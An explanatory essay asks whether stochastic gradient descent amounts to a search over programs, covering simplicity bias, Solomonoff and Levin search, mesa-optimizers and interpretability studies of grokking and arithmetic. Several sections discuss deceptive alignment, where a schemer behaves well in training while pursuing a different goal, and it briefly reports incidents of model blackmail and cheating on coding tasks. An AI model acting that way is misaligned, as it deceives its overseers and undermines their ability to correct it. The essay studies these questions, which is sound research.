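# Is stochastic gradient descent a search over programs?

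## What happens in training, and what would make it a search?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks, the systems behind modern image classifiers, chatbots and AI agents. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and the biggest networks have many billions. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly makes small changes to them, each in the direction that most reduces the network's error on a small batch of examples. Nobody specifies how the network should do its task, and engineers cannot easily work out its method from the trained weights.

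Some writers on AI risk call training with SGD a search over programs. They argue that a vast number of programs would pass the same training, and that training selects one whose inner workings, and perhaps goals, nobody chose. Critics reply that SGD only adjusts one network, a little at a time, and that the way weights translate into behaviour strongly favours simple functions. The two descriptions lead to different expectations about how a trained network will behave in situations its training did not cover.

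### One step of training

The network f(x) = w₁·w₂·x has two weights and is about the smallest that shows anything interesting. It is trained on one example, in which the input 1 should give the output 1. Both weights start at 0.5, so the network's output for that input is 0.25. The loss measures the error, here as the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs, which is (0.25 − 1)² = 0.5625.

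The gradient is the list of slopes, one per weight, where each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For w₁ the slope is 2·(w₁w₂ − 1)·w₂, which is 2 × (−0.75) × 0.5 = −0.75, and by symmetry w₂ has the same slope. A negative slope means that raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.1, each weight moves downhill by 0.1 times the size of its slope, from 0.5 to 0.575. The output rises to about 0.331 and the loss falls to about 0.448. After about a dozen steps, both weights are within one per cent of 1.

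Real training works the same way on a far larger scale, except that each step estimates the slopes from a small random batch of the data. These estimates are noisy, which is why the method is called "stochastic". Here, "SGD" also covers popular variants such as Adam, which rescale the steps. The argument relies on the fact that each step uses only the slopes at the current weights and no information about any other setting of the weights.

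### From weights to functions

Every pair of weights whose product is 1, such as 1 and 1, 4 and 0.25, or −2 and −0.5, computes the same function, f(x) = x. Which pair training reaches depends on where it starts. From 2 and 0.1, the same update rule ends near 2.03 and 0.49. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) introduced the name "parameter-function map" for the rule that takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. SGD changes the weights, but behaviour on new inputs depends on the function, so the map determines how a change in the weights affects that behaviour.

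The map can assign much more of weight space to some functions than to others. If both weights are drawn uniformly at random between −2 and 2, their product lands within 0.1 of zero about 11.7% of the time, but within 0.1 of one only about 3.5% of the time, although the two bands are equally wide. Random weights therefore give a probability distribution over functions before any data come in, called the prior, P(f). Discarding every draw that fails to fit the training data leaves the posterior. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) defines the posterior probability of a function that fits the data S as P(f)/P(S), where P(S) is the total prior probability of all the functions that fit. A function that doesn't fit gets zero. The data only rule functions out, so the relative probabilities of the remaining functions are the same as in the prior.

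In the toy network, only one candidate fits the single example, but normally far too many fit the data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with a function f from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same nineteen numbers. The only observations are that f sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions (19¹⁶) agree with these observations, and they are split equally among the nineteen possible values of f(0). Most people say f(0) is 0, because they have f(x) = x in mind. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taking remainders after division by 19, also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method favour one solution when several fit the data. Without it there is no generalization at all, and past experience cannot supply it from nothing, because learning from past problems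 is itself a learning problem.

Most of this debate concerns a bias toward simplicity. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that produces a given object or function. A very short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost certainly not much shorter than the list itself. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, is an ideal method of prediction based on this measure. It weights every program consistent with the data, halving the weight for each extra bit of length.

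No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, emphasizes a less well-known difficulty. Changing the language changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, but for any one object, we can make that constant as large as we like by choosing a suitable language. A "simplicity bias" therefore means little without a specified measure of description length.

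### Four things "search over programs" can mean

The most literal search over programs is enumeration, which means listing programs from the shortest upwards, running each on the training data and stopping at the first that fits. The number of programs doubles with every bit of length, so at 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ to try. SGD doesn't do this, but it could still arrive at the kind of program such a search would find. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) presents language-model training as an implicit search for programs of minimal complexity. That claim relies heavily on the word "implicit". And because any computable predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction under some choice of universal machine, as Sterkenburg points out, we can predict very little from that label alone.

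In a uniform draw, by contrast, every candidate that fits is equally likely to come out. A counting argument infers that training will probably produce a network with property X because more possible networks have X, so it must assume something close to a uniform draw. If the draw is over functions, that assumption is false for any network that generalizes, because a function drawn this way would do no better than chance on every input outside the training data, as the arithmetic of the nineteen numbers shows. Defenders of counting arguments can instead assume a uniform draw over weights, but the toy network shows that this makes some functions more likely than others.

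That retreat leads to the weighted draw, in which any function that fits the data can come out, but some are far more likely than others. In the standard procedure, guess and check, one fixes a prior distribution over weights and draws complete settings from it until the training loss falls below a threshold (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*). The result is statistically the same as one draw from the posterior. In the toy network, with weights between −2 and 2 and a loss threshold of 0.01, about one draw in 29 succeeds. With billions of weights, a success would take impossibly long, but the distribution of outcomes is still well defined, and researchers can compare SGD against it.

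How closely the weighting follows program length is a separate question. Experiments on small networks, including those in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), show a strong bias towards simple functions, but Sterkenburg doubts that it makes sense to treat such a bias as a stand-in for Solomonoff's prior. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly and can in principle run any program. When he drew their weights independently in ever larger networks, either networks with small weights became vanishingly rare or almost no network ever produced any output. His result is partial, but it does not support the idea that random weights amount to random short programs.

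The last sense of search is incremental modification, in which one candidate exists at a time and each new one is a small change to the one before. This literally describes SGD, and it also describes a programmer who fixes code by small edits. Computer scientists have long called such procedures "local search", so it is correct to call SGD a search in this sense, but doing so does not imply that training draws from a vast space.

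### Two questions that people run together

Whether a process takes its next candidate from anywhere in the space or only from near the current one is a separate question from what makes some outcomes likelier than others. A purely local process can have the same distribution of outcomes as a weighted random draw. Critics sometimes conclude that SGD is nothing like a draw from a space of programs because it is local, but this doesn't follow.

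The clearest example comes from physics. Each gradient step includes a small random kick, drawn from a bell curve, and weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero. Each step still uses only the slope at the current weights. Yet if the steps are tiny and the process runs long enough, the probability of being at any given setting of the weights becomes proportional to exp(−loss/temperature), where the loss includes the weight-decay term and the size of the kicks sets the temperature. This is a softened Bayesian posterior, which leaves some probability for settings with a small error, and weight decay acts as a bell-curve prior over the weights. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) contains the derivation. In the toy network, the kicks would move the weights back and forth along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and eventually it would not matter whether they had started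 at 0.5 and 0.5 or at 2 and 0.1.

Ordinary SGD takes the same kind of step, but its noise comes from the choice of batch and has more structure, as *A unified theory of feature learning in RNNs and DNNs* (2026) notes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) extends the result to SGD by assuming small steps, batches much smaller than the data set, and noise whose pattern changes only slowly across weight space. Real training may not satisfy these conditions, and Mingard and colleagues warn that the settling may take prohibitively long. The physics therefore proves that local steps are compatible with a global distribution, but not that the two occur together in practice.

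Mingard and colleagues give a rougher argument that does not need the process to settle. A function's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which SGD ends at that function. If the weights that compute one function fill many orders of magnitude more volume than those of its rivals, its basin of attraction will probably be larger too. They point to the evolution of RNA molecules, where mutation and selection work locally but still tend to reach first the shapes that random sequences most often fold into. In small classifiers, they found the match they expected between the posterior and the optimizer, but it weakened when they randomized 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior much less lopsided. The functions that turned up under both methods then held 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the optimizer's.

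Much of the theory assumes the match. Valle Pérez and colleagues did so openly, with the informal premise that SGD samples close to uniformly from the weights with zero training error. The evidence on guess and check is mixed. Alexander and colleagues proved that in one simplified model, guess and check falls to chance as width grows, while gradient descent generalizes well. But *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training data grow. A middle position seems the most plausible. In *Almost Bayesian* (2025), the outcomes of SGD follow the posterior after a correction for how accessible each region of weight space is. The correction is needed because SGD cannot reasonably reach some regions that hold substantial posterior probability.

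### Where the readings come apart

Suppose a laboratory trains the same network on the same data many times, with new random starting weights and a new order of examples each time. Enumeration would return the same program every time. Under a uniform draw over functions, the runs would agree on the training data and match only by chance elsewhere. Under a weighted draw, they would agree wherever a few functions hold most of the posterior, and the starting weights would carry no information about the result. Under incremental modification, the outcome could depend on the random start, the order of the data and the early steps, which is called path dependence. Two runs that share their first thousand steps should then end up more alike than two that share none. Agreement in behaviour does not quite settle the matter, because two networks can compute the same function by different internal steps,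 or mechanisms.

Short programs that are hard to reach make a sharper test. A combination lock, for example, does not open with nine correct digits out of ten. A program that contains the combination may be very short. Enumeration would find it in its turn, and a weighted draw would produce it with a probability equal to its share of the posterior. A process of small improvements gets no signal from a partly correct combination, so it would probably miss the program and settle on a longer one whose parts each lowered the loss when they were added. Musat's main theorem is that in his looped networks the smallest possible size of the weights tracks Kolmogorov complexity (divided by its logarithm), so an ideal minimizer would find close to the shortest description. The theorem is about the best possible setting of the weights and leaves open whether training reaches it.

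The same distinctions apply to goals. Suppose several different goals would each lead a network to behave well throughout its training. If training works like enumeration, the outcome depends on which goal takes the fewest bits to specify. If it works like a uniform draw, an unintended goal is close to certain, because nearly all conceivable goals differ from the intended one. If it works like a weighted draw, the number of unintended goals is irrelevant. What matters is how much of weight space they fill together, which might be a tiny fraction or most of it, and finding out would take measurement or a good theory of the parameter-function map. If training is incremental, the outcome depends on which goal first improved performance, what the network could already compute at that point, and whether every stage on the way lowered the loss. On this view, someone who expects a schemer, a model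 that behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal it intends to pursue later, would have to describe how training could reach that goal through such stages. Neither weighting nor locality guarantees the intended goal, though, because an unintended one can be both simple and easy to reach.

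## Where did the idea that training searches over programs come from?

The idea is older than modern deep learning, and at first it described procedures that run one program after another. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) wanted to predict how a long sequence of symbols continues. He weighted programs using a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), which he wrote in the mid-1980s and which went online decades later, uses coin tosses to explain why shorter programs get more weight. If the machine is fed random bits, the prior probability of a sequence is the chance that the output begins with it, and a short program is more likely to come up by chance than a long one. Solomonoff added that however long we have looked for a regularity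 in some data, ten more minutes might reveal one.

Solomonoff's ideal is uncomputable, but Leonid Levin found a version that a computer can run. In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), he stated that every problem whose solutions are quick to check has an algorithm as fast as the best possible one, up to a constant factor and a modest added term. Levin later recalled that he reached this result by adapting the constructions of Kolmogorov and Solomonoff.

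The method, as Solomonoff describes it, gives each candidate solution a probability p and a time t, which is how long it takes to generate and test. It sets a time budget and tests every candidate for which t/p is below that budget. If none works, it doubles the budget and starts again. By Solomonoff's bound, finding a given solution takes less than 2t/p. For a 20-bit program that takes a thousand steps to test, the bound is about two billion steps, which a modern computer can run quickly. For a 50-bit program that takes just as long to test, it is over two billion billion. This increase is easy to miss because it is all in Levin's "constant factor".

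Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the method to neural networks in *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), which searched for short programs that print a network's weights. *Searching for Neural Networks with Low Kolmogorov Complexity* (Piepenbrock and Brugman, 2020) reproduced two of his experiments with a systematic version of the search. In one of them, a network has 100 inputs, each on or off, and must output how many are on. The correct weights are all 1, but there are only three training examples. Gradient descent does badly because an input that is off in all three examples gives no signal about its weight. The program search needed only 74 runs to find two programs, each four numbers long, that print the correct weights. One of them, 1 0 2 0, means "print the content of cell 0, then jump back to cell 0". Cell 0 contains a 1 only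 because 1 is the code for "print", which illustrates how program length depends on the language.

So a literal search over programs can beat gradient descent, at least on a task this small. Schmidhuber restricted his claim to toy problems and wrote that much remained to be done before the method could handle large ones. The method never became a way to train large networks. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) lists his work among the theoretically attractive approaches that did not lead directly to a practical, scalable training objective.

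Schmidhuber had also looked for simple networks through local search, without enumerating programs. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) describes an algorithm that looks for large connected regions of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. Weights in such a region need less precision, so they take fewer bits to describe. The algorithm requires computation of the same order as backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

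### The search moves into weight space

The best-known modern statement of the idea is *Software 2.0*, by Andrej Karpathy (2017), then director of AI at Tesla. Karpathy wrote that an ordinary programmer picks out one point in "program space" by writing each line of code. Someone who trains a neural network instead supplies a data set, which defines the desired behaviour, and an architecture, which marks out a region of program space for the computer to search. He added that this region is continuous and that SGD makes the search "(somewhat surprisingly) efficient".

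He used the phrase to predict that programmers would spend less time writing code and more time collecting and cleaning data. This prediction does not depend on SGD comparing many finished programs or preferring the shortest. He also warned that it is very hard to tell how the resulting network works, so engineers will often have to choose between a model they understand that is 90% accurate and one they don't that is 99% accurate.

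François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, also wrote about this at the time but used the words differently. He reserved "program synthesis" for a discrete search that writes source code, and contrasted it with adjusting the numbers in a fixed program, which is how he saw training a neural network. Murfet (2018), in *Spaces of programs and synthesis*, surveyed these writings and complained that "space of programs" is usually an evocative way to say "set of programs". In a mere set, no program is near any other. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra had argued that this is always true of digital code, since changing a single bit can change everything a program does.

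Murfet thought neural networks were an exception. Every setting of the weights is an algorithm, and differentiating that algorithm gives the slope of the loss, so there is a meaningful direction from each program to a slightly better one. I think this is the best defence of Karpathy's wording. It also shows how far the meaning had moved from Levin's, since in his search a failed program gives no information beyond the fact that it failed.

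### Daemons and mesa-optimizers

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, the idea that training searches over programs comes partly from Solomonoff's ideal. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior, Solomonoff's weighting of all programs, might contain hostile programs. Some short programs simulate a whole universe with simple laws, and intelligent beings could evolve in it. If those beings worked out that someone was basing decisions on the prior, they could make their program predict well until a wrong prediction served their purposes.

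*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* describes a technical problem with the argument. The universal prior is uncomputable, so beings inside a computable program can't use it or simulate anyone who does, and it is unclear what it would mean for them to look for universes in which someone uses it. Approximations may solve this problem. A bigger obstacle to applying the argument to SGD is that it needs programs with almost unlimited running time, while an ordinary network does a fixed amount of computation per pass, as Karpathy points out.

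Christiano's next version was closer to machine learning. In *Open question* (2018), he imagines searching for an algorithm that has made good predictions in the past and then relying on it in the future. The search may return what he calls a "daemon", an algorithm with goals of its own that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. When conditions change, it may no longer have a reason to predict well. He asks whether this could happen even in a minimal circuit, the smallest circuit that does the job. One proposed answer is that it could, because the smallest circuit might itself learn as it runs, and that learning might produce the daemon.

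Christiano described all this as very informal and did not know whether the problem was real. He wanted a strong argument that alignment was solved, and did not consider "seems to work in practice" sufficient. An idealized search is reasonable to study for that purpose, because a method that fails even with a perfect search has a basic flaw. An idealized search is less useful for predicting what SGD will find.

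Eliezer Yudkowsky's term "optimization daemons" grew out of discussions of humans and evolution. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, thought "daemon" made the systems sound too human and replaced it. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, the person who designed a bottle cap was an optimizer, but the cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without doing any searching.

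"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls training the base optimizer and the criterion it uses the base objective. If the trained network is itself an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word it translates as "below") and calls whatever the network optimizes for its mesa-objective. Programmers specify only the base objective, and the mesa-objective can differ from it. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its behavior in training would be the same either way. The difference would show in a maze with blue doors and other red objects. The paper also describes a more dangerous case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. Later writers call a similar kind of model a schemer.

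Hubinger and colleagues write in their introduction that learning algorithms search through possible parameters, and in their glossary that the base optimizer "searches through algorithms". They note that almost all training methods are local, and they do not mean that the base optimizer chooses among finished algorithms. They use the term "reachability" for how hard it is for the base optimizer to find a given algorithm. A local method can reach a mesa-optimizer only along a path on which performance improves almost all the way. They warn that this might be a serious obstacle, since a large part of an optimizer may have to be in place before it improves performance at all.

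They give two main reasons to expect mesa-optimizers anyway. The first is a toy model of varied tasks. Suppose training can apply P bits of "optimization power", roughly the number of times it can halve the set of remaining options, and must prepare the network for N kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Giving the network the ability to do x bits of search for itself costs f(x) bits. Training spreads the rest over the N situations, so each one gets

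(P − f(x))/N + x.

If every bit of internal search takes ten bits to build, so that f(x) = 10x, this equals P/N + x(1 − 10/N). Internal search is then a waste with fewer than ten kinds of situation, but it helps with more than ten, and helps more as the number grows. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model rests on many questionable simplifications.

The other reason training might produce an optimizer is compression. Writing down the route through one long maze takes many bits, but a general program for solving mazes is short. A base optimizer that strongly favours short descriptions might therefore produce a solver for every maze after training on a single one. A penalty on running time would instead favour rules worked out in advance. So the outcome depends heavily on which kind of simplicity real training favours, and "Risks from Learned Optimization" had no measurements of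 this. It gave no examples of mesa-optimizers arising unprompted, and expressed the view that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous ones.

### "Grown, not crafted"

In a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky argued that training a system hard on an objective does not give the system that objective, and that the first good solutions a realistic search finds will not have it. His argument depends on the order in which training finds solutions as well as on how many exist.

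Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which describes AI as "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts a network's numbers, because they wrote it, but they don't understand what the numbers do after training. Karpathy made almost the same observation about the 99% accurate model, but Yudkowsky and Soares draw a much stronger conclusion, that the preferences of a mature AI will be practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own".

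The opacity of a trained model doesn't by itself show that its goals will be alien. Dog breeders knew nothing about genes and still got dogs that herd sheep. The argument also has to show that selecting for behaviour is a poor way to control motives, and for this Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on the example of evolution. They say that nobody who watched natural selection at work could have predicted that humans would love ice cream.

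Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who founded the AI company Mechanize, responded to Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). Their main objection is that the thesis makes no testable predictions about any system weaker than a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares do cite incidents with existing models, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4, cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a period of antisemitic output from the chatbot Grok. Barnett and colleagues reply that these are all recognizably human failings, which makes them poor evidence of alien drives.

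I find the charge of untestability only partly convincing. Barnett and colleagues also write that millions of people use AI every day in situations its training never covered, and that they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone, although the thesis would most naturally predict such plotting. If that counts against the thesis, then the thesis is testable to some degree. The charge has more force against the way Yudkowsky and Soares treat a model's behaviour. They discount friendly behaviour because developers trained the model to show it, but they count bad behaviour as support. This is partly justified, because misbehaviour that survives training against it is more informative than politeness that training rewarded. Still, someone who reasons this way ought to say what behaviour would count against the thesis.

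Barnett and colleagues' second argument is more directly about what kind of search training is. Natural selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain does and nothing that the animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts every weight directly. They conclude that training resembles human learning more than evolution, and that people mostly absorb what they are taught. For example, someone who grows up where everybody thinks lending money at interest is immoral will very probably think so too.

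Hubinger and colleagues had noticed the same difference six years earlier. They called the genome an "information funnel", noted that deep learning has none, and suggested that such a funnel might favour mesa-optimizers because it forces the brain's design to be compact. They also offered evolution as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, a proof that optimization can produce optimizers with other goals. Evolution supports that modest claim well, but it is much weaker support for the claim that misaligned goals are nearly certain.

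### The same idea as good news

People at the leading AI companies have often drawn confidence from the comparison with program search. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote his doctoral thesis on Solomonoff induction. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given talks on compression and related ideas. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked his colleague Dan Selsam why unsupervised learning works, Selsam answered "compression" and described Solomonoff induction as the ideal intelligence.

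Some researchers at these companies, and in the field that studies the insides of networks, go further and think deep learning succeeds because it is a workable form of program synthesis. By "program" they mean roughly a solution built from simple parts that each handle only a few inputs. Large networks could memorize their training data, yet they do well on new data, as we should expect if training tends to find compact procedures that capture how the data arose. Most machine learning researchers do not share this view. Its supporters grant that gradient descent looks nothing like enumeration, and that they can't yet explain how a method using only local information would find such programs so efficiently. One conjecture is that simpler programs lie on the way to more complex ones, so training can build them up in stages.

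The optimists' compact, general procedure is what Hubinger and colleagues thought a mesa-optimizer would be. The same pressure towards compression that explains good generalization in the optimists' account produces an unwanted optimizer in theirs. The accounts can both be right. In the maze example, an agent could learn an excellent general method of navigation and use it to reach red things. Showing that training finds short programs would therefore do little to settle the argument about risk, unless we also knew where in those programs the goals come from and how many bits the intended goal takes.

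### Did the worry about schemers start with Solomonoff?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two critics of the argument that training will produce schemers, think that this literature was inspired by Christiano's speculations about hostile minds inside Solomonoff induction. If so, people first worried about an uncomputable ideal and later applied the worry to SGD, which works quite differently. Defenders of the worry reject this history. One replied that concern about scheming is much older than Christiano's essays, and that arguments about trained models never involve life evolving inside a simulated universe. The same defender conceded that people sometimes reasoned about scheming from intuitions about the space of all Turing machines, but said this was never central. Another defender, who had used Solomonoff's mathematics in the dispute, said he did so to expose an error in the critics' reasoning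 and that it was not why he expected deception.

The written record partly supports both sides. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano extended his concern about priors to neural networks. He wrote that fitting a network implicitly uses a "wrong" prior, which makes it generalize in ways people would not endorse, and he thought this was an alignment problem. Hubinger and colleagues cite his 2016 essay, but for a hypothetical base optimizer that looks for the program with the shortest source code. They find it more plausible that the result would be an optimizer in that case, but say in the next sentence that this is less clear for realistic training methods.

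Belrose and Pope have therefore identified a real source of the worry, but evolution was another, and the toy model of varied tasks depends on neither. Even a complete history would not show whether SGD produces schemers. But the history is a reason to check whether any argument that relies on "search" still works for a local method like SGD.

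## Do trained networks contain programs?

Every neural network is a program in the trivial sense that a computer runs it. People who call deep learning a form of program synthesis use "program" in a stronger sense, to mean a solution built from simple pieces that each handle only a few inputs. A logic gate, for example, takes two or three bits, and a Turing machine reads one cell of its tape at a time. The limit on inputs is essential because a piece that took in the whole input could store an answer for every case.

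A network's architecture has been compared to a blank programmable chip, a grid of logic that an engineer can configure into many circuits. In this comparison, training supplies the configuration. A network can reproduce any circuit of logic gates without growing unreasonably large, so networks can certainly contain programs of this kind, but it is less clear that SGD produces them.

Some of the early evidence came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Researchers followed the strongest connections from layer to layer and found that a unit for dog heads gets its input from units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same edge detectors help recognize wheels, faces and buildings. We would expect a program to reuse parts in this way, but classifying photographs has no exact rule to compare the network with, whereas arithmetic does.

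### The same answers from a table and a rule

Addition modulo 113 is addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. One network could use a table with 12,769 entries, one for each pair of numbers, and another could use the rule "add, and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more". The parameter-function map sends both networks to the same function, because they give the same answer for every pair. The function's Kolmogorov complexity doesn't distinguish them either, because the function has a short description however a network computes it.

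A program in the sense above is therefore a mechanism. We have to examine a trained network's internals to find out whether it computes a simple function in a simple way, because evidence that training prefers simple functions does not show this.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for a small transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots. They trained it on 30% of the pairs, about 3,800, and tested it on the rest. Every step used all the training pairs, so there was no batch noise. The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

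The trained network places each number on a circle. In the simplest version, consecutive numbers are 1/113 of a full turn apart, about 3.19 degrees. The number 100 is then at 318.6 degrees and 50 is at 159.3 degrees. These angles add up to 477.9 degrees. Removing a full turn, which is the same as subtracting 113, leaves 117.9 degrees, the position of 37.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, so it can't add angles directly. Its middle layers use two identities from school trigonometry instead:

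cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

Here a and b are the two numbers, and w is the angle of one step. The last layers then give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

With only one circle, the right answer would score 1 and the nearest wrong answer 0.998. The network uses five circles, on which one step is 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 or 52/113 of a turn, and adds up the scores. At the right answer all five cosines equal 1, while at wrong answers they partly cancel. If the five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no wrong answer scores above 2.6. The particular step sizes depend on the training run. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) reports that the selected frequencies, which set the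 step sizes, varied across six retrainings with the same settings.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account against the weights. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 respond almost entirely to one of the five frequencies. Removing any one of these frequencies from the output raised the loss sharply. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise. The network was given no information about circles, yet it learned something very close to a program in the strict sense, with small parts that each handle one circle and a final step that combines them.

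### The rule forms before the accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could check when in training the network began to use them. Their "restricted loss" measures how well the network does when its output keeps only these frequencies. The "excluded loss" measures how well it does on the training pairs without them. A memorized table should still work fairly well without these frequencies, since it doesn't depend on a few particular ones.

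For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorizes, and the five frequencies contribute nothing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, ordinary training and test loss both stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss starts to fall, which means that the network is gradually relying less on memorized answers and more on the circles. Test loss drops suddenly between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the remaining memorization disappears. Accuracy therefore jumps after the rule is in place, when the memorized part stops interfering with it.

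These measures are of limited use as a warning, because Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished network before they could define them. They also had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

Weight decay drives much of the change. Once the network fits the training pairs, their error barely changes the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. The circles produce the right answers with smaller weights than the memorized table does, so weight decay favours the circles. With less weight decay the network took much longer to generalize, and without weight decay or a similar penalty it did not grok at all. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) draws the same contrast and hypothesizes that only two families of circuits, one memorizing and one generalizing, matter for the loss on this task.

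So the bias towards the rule came partly from a penalty that the experimenters chose. Musat's theorem, which links small weights to short programs, suggests why such a penalty might work, although the theorem is about looped networks and this one has no loop. The amount of data matters too. When Nanda and colleagues trained on enough pairs, training and test loss fell together, without a long period of memorization.

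### Language models and their partial rules

The modular-addition network was trained on a single task for thousands of epochs with heavy weight decay. Language models learn arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text, and researchers have found less tidy mechanisms inside them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models released between 2021 and 2024, the largest being Llama3-70B. They gave each model short problems such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced parts of its internal activity with those from a different problem, to find which parts affected the answer. In the layers of Llama3-8B that produce the answer, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it. Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly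 raises the scores of the answers in that range. Others respond when a number is even or falls within a certain range. The right answer, 158, gets the highest score because many neurons each raise its score slightly. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

They could sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into such types. To test whether the types mattered, they switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on problems that fitted the pattern, and by less on other problems. The model has several partial rules for each problem, so it can often still answer correctly after losing one.

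Problems that the model got wrong had more relevant neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. These mistakes look different from those of someone who has forgotten a step in a procedure. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training, the heuristics accumulated gradually from the earliest snapshot with good arithmetic. No better method replaced them, and nothing like the clean-up phase occurred.

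By the definition above, these models contain a program for arithmetic, since each neuron checks a simple condition and the model combines the results. The definition requires simple parts, but there can be many of them, and the rule doesn't have to work on numbers outside the usual range. The thousands of neurons used for addition therefore count against the view that training finds something close to the shortest program, but not against the view that it finds only a composition of parts.

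The result warrants caution for two reasons. Nikankin and colleagues chose the types of heuristic themselves by looking for patterns that a person would recognize, and they assigned a neuron to a type if its overlap with that type's pattern passed a threshold. The models also read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. A model that reads digits separately might learn something closer to the digit-by-digit method that children learn.

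### Orbits without gravity

Planetary motion is a good test because Newton's law of gravitation is a very short program that describes a very large amount of data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict where each planet would go next. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

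Vafa and colleagues then briefly trained the same network to predict the gravitational force on a planet from its orbit. A network that had been using Newton's law should do this well, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance, but this network's predictions were poor. They next used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described the predicted forces. It found a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), where m₁ is a mass. The search found Newton's law every time when applied to the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

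They found something similar with the board game Othello. Models that had learned to predict legal moves were further trained to output the board. These models often got the board wrong, but the wrong board allowed the same legal moves as the right one. The models had retained enough information about the board to predict legal moves.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the orbit network's failure to the way it received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network started with no information about which bins were next to each other. Even after training, its internal map of positions was crude, and without accurate distances it could hardly compute a force that depends on them.

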